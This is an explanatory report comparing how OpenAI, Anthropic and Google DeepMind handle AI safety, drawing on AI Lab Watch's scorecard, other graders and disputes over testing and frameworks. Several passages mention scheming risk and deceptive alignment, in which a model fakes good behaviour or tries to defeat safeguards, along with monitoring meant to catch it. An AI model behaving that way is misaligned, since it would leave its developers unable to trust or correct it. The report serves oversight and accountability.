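There were also new reports of hurried testing. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quoted a current tester from that report who called the practice reckless. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that describing its testing as reduced was not very fair.

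### Enforcement since 2026

All these promises were voluntary, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment set out in version 2 of its framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Stein-Perlman had noted in April 2025 that version 2 was unclear on this condition.

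## How OpenAI compared with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 13 July 2025, Stein-Perlman's company scorecard on AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. Meta came fourth with 5%, and the other three companies each got 3% or less.

### Where the ranking came from

Each total combines scores in seven categories. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points each category adds to OpenAI's total.

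| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Points for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 8.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 5.2 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 2.6 |
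| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0 |

OpenAI's points add up to 17.4. The same calculation gives DeepMind 21.0 and Anthropic 27.5.

In the scheming category, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare to catch models that fake good behaviour, especially models used inside the company. Extreme security means protecting a model's weights and code from even the world's most capable hacking organizations by the time AI is greatly speeding up research. A company earned planning points for working out what it would do if dangerous capabilities arrived soon and safety turned out to be hard.

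OpenAI scored higher than DeepMind in the two categories closest to the beta framework's promises, risk assessment and sharing information on risks. If Stein-Perlman had counted only those two, at the same relative weights, Anthropic would have scored 42%, OpenAI 32% and DeepMind 25%. DeepMind more than made up the difference in other categories, gaining 2.7 points on OpenAI for safety research, 1.6 for planning, 1.3 for scheming and 0.6 for security. OpenAI came third mainly because Stein-Perlman thought it did less to support safety research and had no real plan. The beta framework didn't commit OpenAI to much on either, so the ranking doesn't measure whether OpenAI broke its promises.

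The scoring weights reflect what Stein-Perlman feared most. In *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, he wrote that he wasn't very worried about people misusing models through a company's API, the interface customers' software uses to reach a model. He thought this problem was relatively easy to solve and that everyone would notice it before it threatened humanity's existence. He worried more about misaligned models and stolen model weights. Someone who disagreed might swap the scoring weights for scheming and misuse, but that would only cut DeepMind's lead over OpenAI from 3.6 points to 3.0.

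Readers also questioned the numbers. Stein-Perlman (2025) announced this version in May in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee, asked why the site then displayed so many. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that a more cautious design would convey less. Another reader, Anders Lindström, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% actually meant, and got no reply. The scores can show that one company did more of what Stein-Perlman wanted than another, but OpenAI's 17% doesn't measure how safe the company was.

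AI Lab Watch rebuilt its scorecard from scratch for the May 2025 version, so the scores don't show a trend. Anthropic's fall from 48% in 2024 doesn't mean that its safety work got worse. When the site launched in 2024, a reader described OpenAI and Anthropic as its "least-bad options". DeepMind had overtaken OpenAI by 2025, but the new criteria may explain that just as well as anything the companies did.

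### Three weak frameworks

In November 2024, Stein-Perlman had compared the text of the three companies' safety frameworks. The main promises looked like this:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | At least every six months | "Aiming" for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | As often as needed, including every doubling of effective compute |
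| What a worrying result triggers | Set standards for security and, for CBRN, deployment | A plan for mitigations, which the company still has to write | Tighter security, and mitigations before release |
| Internal deployment | Mostly covered, but only against misuse | Mentioned at higher levels, but only against misuse | Not directly covered |

Anthropic had made the firmest promises. If tests suggested that a model might have crossed the CBRN threshold, Anthropic had to put its ASL-3 protections in place and, until it did, restrict deployment or pause training. Stein-Perlman still found the thresholds imprecise and the protections abstract, and Anthropic hadn't defined anything beyond ASL-3.

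DeepMind's framework described several levels of protection but didn't connect them to its Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which DeepMind thought a model could become dangerous. DeepMind said it hoped to connect them later. Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework had no plan for responding to dangerous capabilities and didn't really contain other commitments.

DeepMind updated its framework in February 2025 to recommend a level of security for each capability threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the levels were low and called the document "not very commitment-y", pointing to phrases such as "intend to evaluate" and to a warning that the recommendations might change. However, he was pleased that DeepMind had addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. DeepMind proposed to monitor for this and to test whether its safeguards would work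 against a model trying to defeat them. He wrote that no other company's framework seriously discussed the problem.

Later that month, after several more companies had published frameworks around the Paris AI summit, he called them all "mostly toothless". He said a company that wanted its framework to change nothing would set vague or extremely high thresholds, leave the tests unspecified, promise to make the model safe somehow, and have nobody check. He thought the new frameworks from Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon basically fit that description, and that OpenAI's was "similarly vague". He called Anthropic's "fine except it only goes up to ASL-3", but said it offered little accountability and had nothing on controlling a model that might be scheming.

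He added that OpenAI was "untrustworthy in general and has a bad history on Preparedness in particular", and he made no similar remark about the conduct of the other two companies. He also wrote that OpenAI's framework had "no accountability", which is too harsh as a description of the text. OpenAI had promised independent audits and given its board the power to overrule management, which on paper was more than DeepMind offered. The remark makes sense only if OpenAI gets no credit for promising audits that it apparently hadn't carried out.

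He had labelled these verdicts brief and "without justification". When a reader objected to the one on xAI, saying its thresholds were concrete and not extremely high, he agreed and apologized for his sloppiness.

Anthropic also withdrew promises. In an early 2025 revision, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That commitment would have forced it to say what lay beyond ASL-3. Anthropic explained in its list of changes that the old approach added "unnecessary complexity" and that it would reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It did announce the change, unlike OpenAI when it narrowed its promise on fine-tuning. Stein-Perlman wrote that part of the explanation confused him, and that he was sad Anthropic had also removed the "accountability" wording and a commitment to specify how it would argue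 that models capable of AI research were safe.

### Final models and safety buffers

The companies also differed on which version of a model to test. OpenAI seemed to plan to test the final model, but it tested a weaker checkpoint of o1. DeepMind said it relied on a safety buffer, but as of December 2024 it hadn't specified the buffer's size, as far as Stein-Perlman knew. Anthropic's original policy also used a buffer, but Stein-Perlman thought its replacement didn't properly follow either method, and he called the remaining buffer "very weak".

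DeepMind's buffer soon had an effect. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind wrote that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revision in the next few months might reach the dangerous level. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), a critique of several companies' reports, Stein-Perlman wrote that the model had apparently triggered the warning by solving 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set. He objected that DeepMind hadn't said what the dangerous level was or how it would recognize it. He also expected that the model would have done much better with better tools. If so, the real margin was smaller than DeepMind thought. But DeepMind's approach was still an improvement on the o1 tests, which had no margin.

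### The same questions for all three

Stein-Perlman distrusted OpenAI, but his reviews from 2025 suggest that he read its test results no less charitably than other companies'. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he asked why each company thought its results showed that its models weren't dangerous, and found the companies usually didn't explain.

| Company | Help with biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
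|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four tests. OpenAI didn't explain why the model was still below its High threshold. | Deep research solved 70% of professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI didn't say what score would be dangerous. |
| Google DeepMind | For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave results on six multiple-choice tests and no comparison with people. | The scores were low enough to suggest safety, but DeepMind didn't give its thresholds. |
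| Anthropic | It said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds, but mostly didn't say what they meant or which tests mattered. | It said Claude Opus 4 did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but gave no scores. |

Stein-Perlman was equally critical of how the companies drew out their models' abilities, and his most damaging example came from Anthropic. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older version. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for that version was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two versions, so Anthropic's results may reflect its testing more than Claude's abilities. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he hadn't investigated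 it, so part of the difference between the two groups' scores may have another cause.

Small choices in reporting could have a similar effect. In its only test of AI research ability, DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman preferred the second method because real users can try again and keep the best answer. OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed only one attempt at such tasks, though Anthropic had once planned to allow ten, for much the reason he gave.

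He also noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing a limitation of one of its biology tests. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company wrote that the model had done so well on the test that it could no longer be used to rule out danger. For Claude 4, Anthropic reported that its models were below the test's threshold but didn't repeat the warning.

He said that he had cherry-picked his examples of poor testing, so they don't show which company tested best. His ranking also changed. In a 2024 post on good practice in testing, he put DeepMind first, OpenAI second and Anthropic level with OpenAI or slightly behind, though he endorsed this order "only weakly" and hadn't judged the quality of particular tests. In the July 2025 scorecard, Anthropic ranked first for risk assessment, OpenAI second and DeepMind third. New test reports and new criteria could both have contributed to the change.

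In April 2025, Stein-Perlman advised people to assume that OpenAI would do whatever its leadership wanted. He had recommended the same assumption for every AI company a few months earlier. He doubted that OpenAI's nonprofit could restrain the company, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, didn't seem to him to be working well. He also thought that safety at DeepMind depended less on better plans from its safety team than on whether leaders would accept moderately burdensome measures, and he later added that the same was true of Anthropic.

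### Incidents he heard about and security he couldn't see

The labs' honesty is harder to compare. When AI Lab Watch published its page of integrity incidents, a reader was pleasantly surprised by how short the DeepMind section was. The reader asked whether this meant anything, or whether Stein-Perlman hadn't looked hard at DeepMind or heard more gossip about companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he lived.

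He told the reader to "read a bit into it", though he conceded that he was in the Bay Area and that people around him were especially aware of what happened at Anthropic. He still gave DeepMind credit, "to some small but positive degree", for mostly avoiding being caught lying or breaking promises.

This seems about right for DeepMind, but it complicates the comparison with OpenAI. DeepMind's framework described what the company intended or recommended, so it contained few commitments that DeepMind could break. OpenAI wrote that it would publish a risk scorecard and commission audits, and anyone could see when these didn't appear. DeepMind's clean record therefore doesn't show that it would have kept stricter promises.

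A reader of the launch post cited a news report that DeepMind was the only leading company to have given the UK's AI safety institute access to a model before release. Stein-Perlman replied that DeepMind deserved only limited credit, because the institute could test only a version with safety training and filters in place. That makes it hard to find out what the underlying model can do.

The objection that he undervalued Google's security has more force. He admitted he couldn't score it properly from public evidence. One reader gave the example of physical security keys for logins, which Google used and others didn't reliably require. The July 2025 scorecard gave DeepMind only 5% for security, partly because that category measured preparation for far stronger attackers.

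A higher security score would have widened DeepMind's lead over OpenAI. With every other score unchanged, DeepMind would have needed about 59% for security to overtake Anthropic. Counting security that outsiders couldn't see could conceivably have put DeepMind first, but it would not have helped OpenAI unless OpenAI also had good security of this kind.

### How other graders ranked the three

Other groups graded the same companies and mostly put OpenAI first or second. In July 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, scored their policies for identifying and reducing AI risks. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and DeepMind 20%, and rated none better than "weak". In a later study, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, to assess what twelve companies' frameworks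 commit them to do. SaferAI was therefore grading the strength of the companies' commitments, and Stein-Perlman would probably have agreed that DeepMind's were weaker than OpenAI's.

Wang and colleagues graded whether companies kept their promises to the White House and put OpenAI first with 83%. The first seven companies to sign, including all three compared here, scored between 50% and 83% and averaged 69%, according to a summary in *Lab Behavior & Industry*.

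The closest match to AI Lab Watch is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which came out in the same month as the July scorecard. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also grades companies mainly on what they do. Seven outside experts graded companies in six areas for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators and survey answers.

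| Grader | What it graded | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Practices that reduce extreme risks | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Risk-management policies | 35% | 20% | 33% |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | Conduct against White House commitments | 50–83% | 50–83% | 83% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Practices and policies in six areas | C+ (2.64) | C- (1.76) | C (2.10) |
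| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Practices and policies in six areas | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) | C (2.28) |

Of these graders, only Stein-Perlman put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 grades suggest that he and its reviewers disagreed less about the companies than about which areas matter most. The institute gave OpenAI a C for risk assessment and DeepMind a C-, and Stein-Perlman also put OpenAI slightly ahead there, at 32% to 29%. DeepMind did better only in existential safety, where the institute gave it a D- and OpenAI an F. In the 2026 edition, that area covers strategy, internal monitoring and safety research, roughly what Stein-Perlman called planning, scheming and boosting research. Those three categories made up 41% of his total, but existential safety was only one of the institute's six areas. OpenAI got better grades in others, such as current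 harms and governance.

By July 2026 DeepMind had lost that advantage too, with a D for existential safety against OpenAI's D+. All three companies got a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI narrowly first because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. But OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ to C since the winter. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades don't cover OpenAI's handling of Astra that August.

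The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. It urged Anthropic to reverse the retreat in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, a power they had held since the 2023 beta framework.
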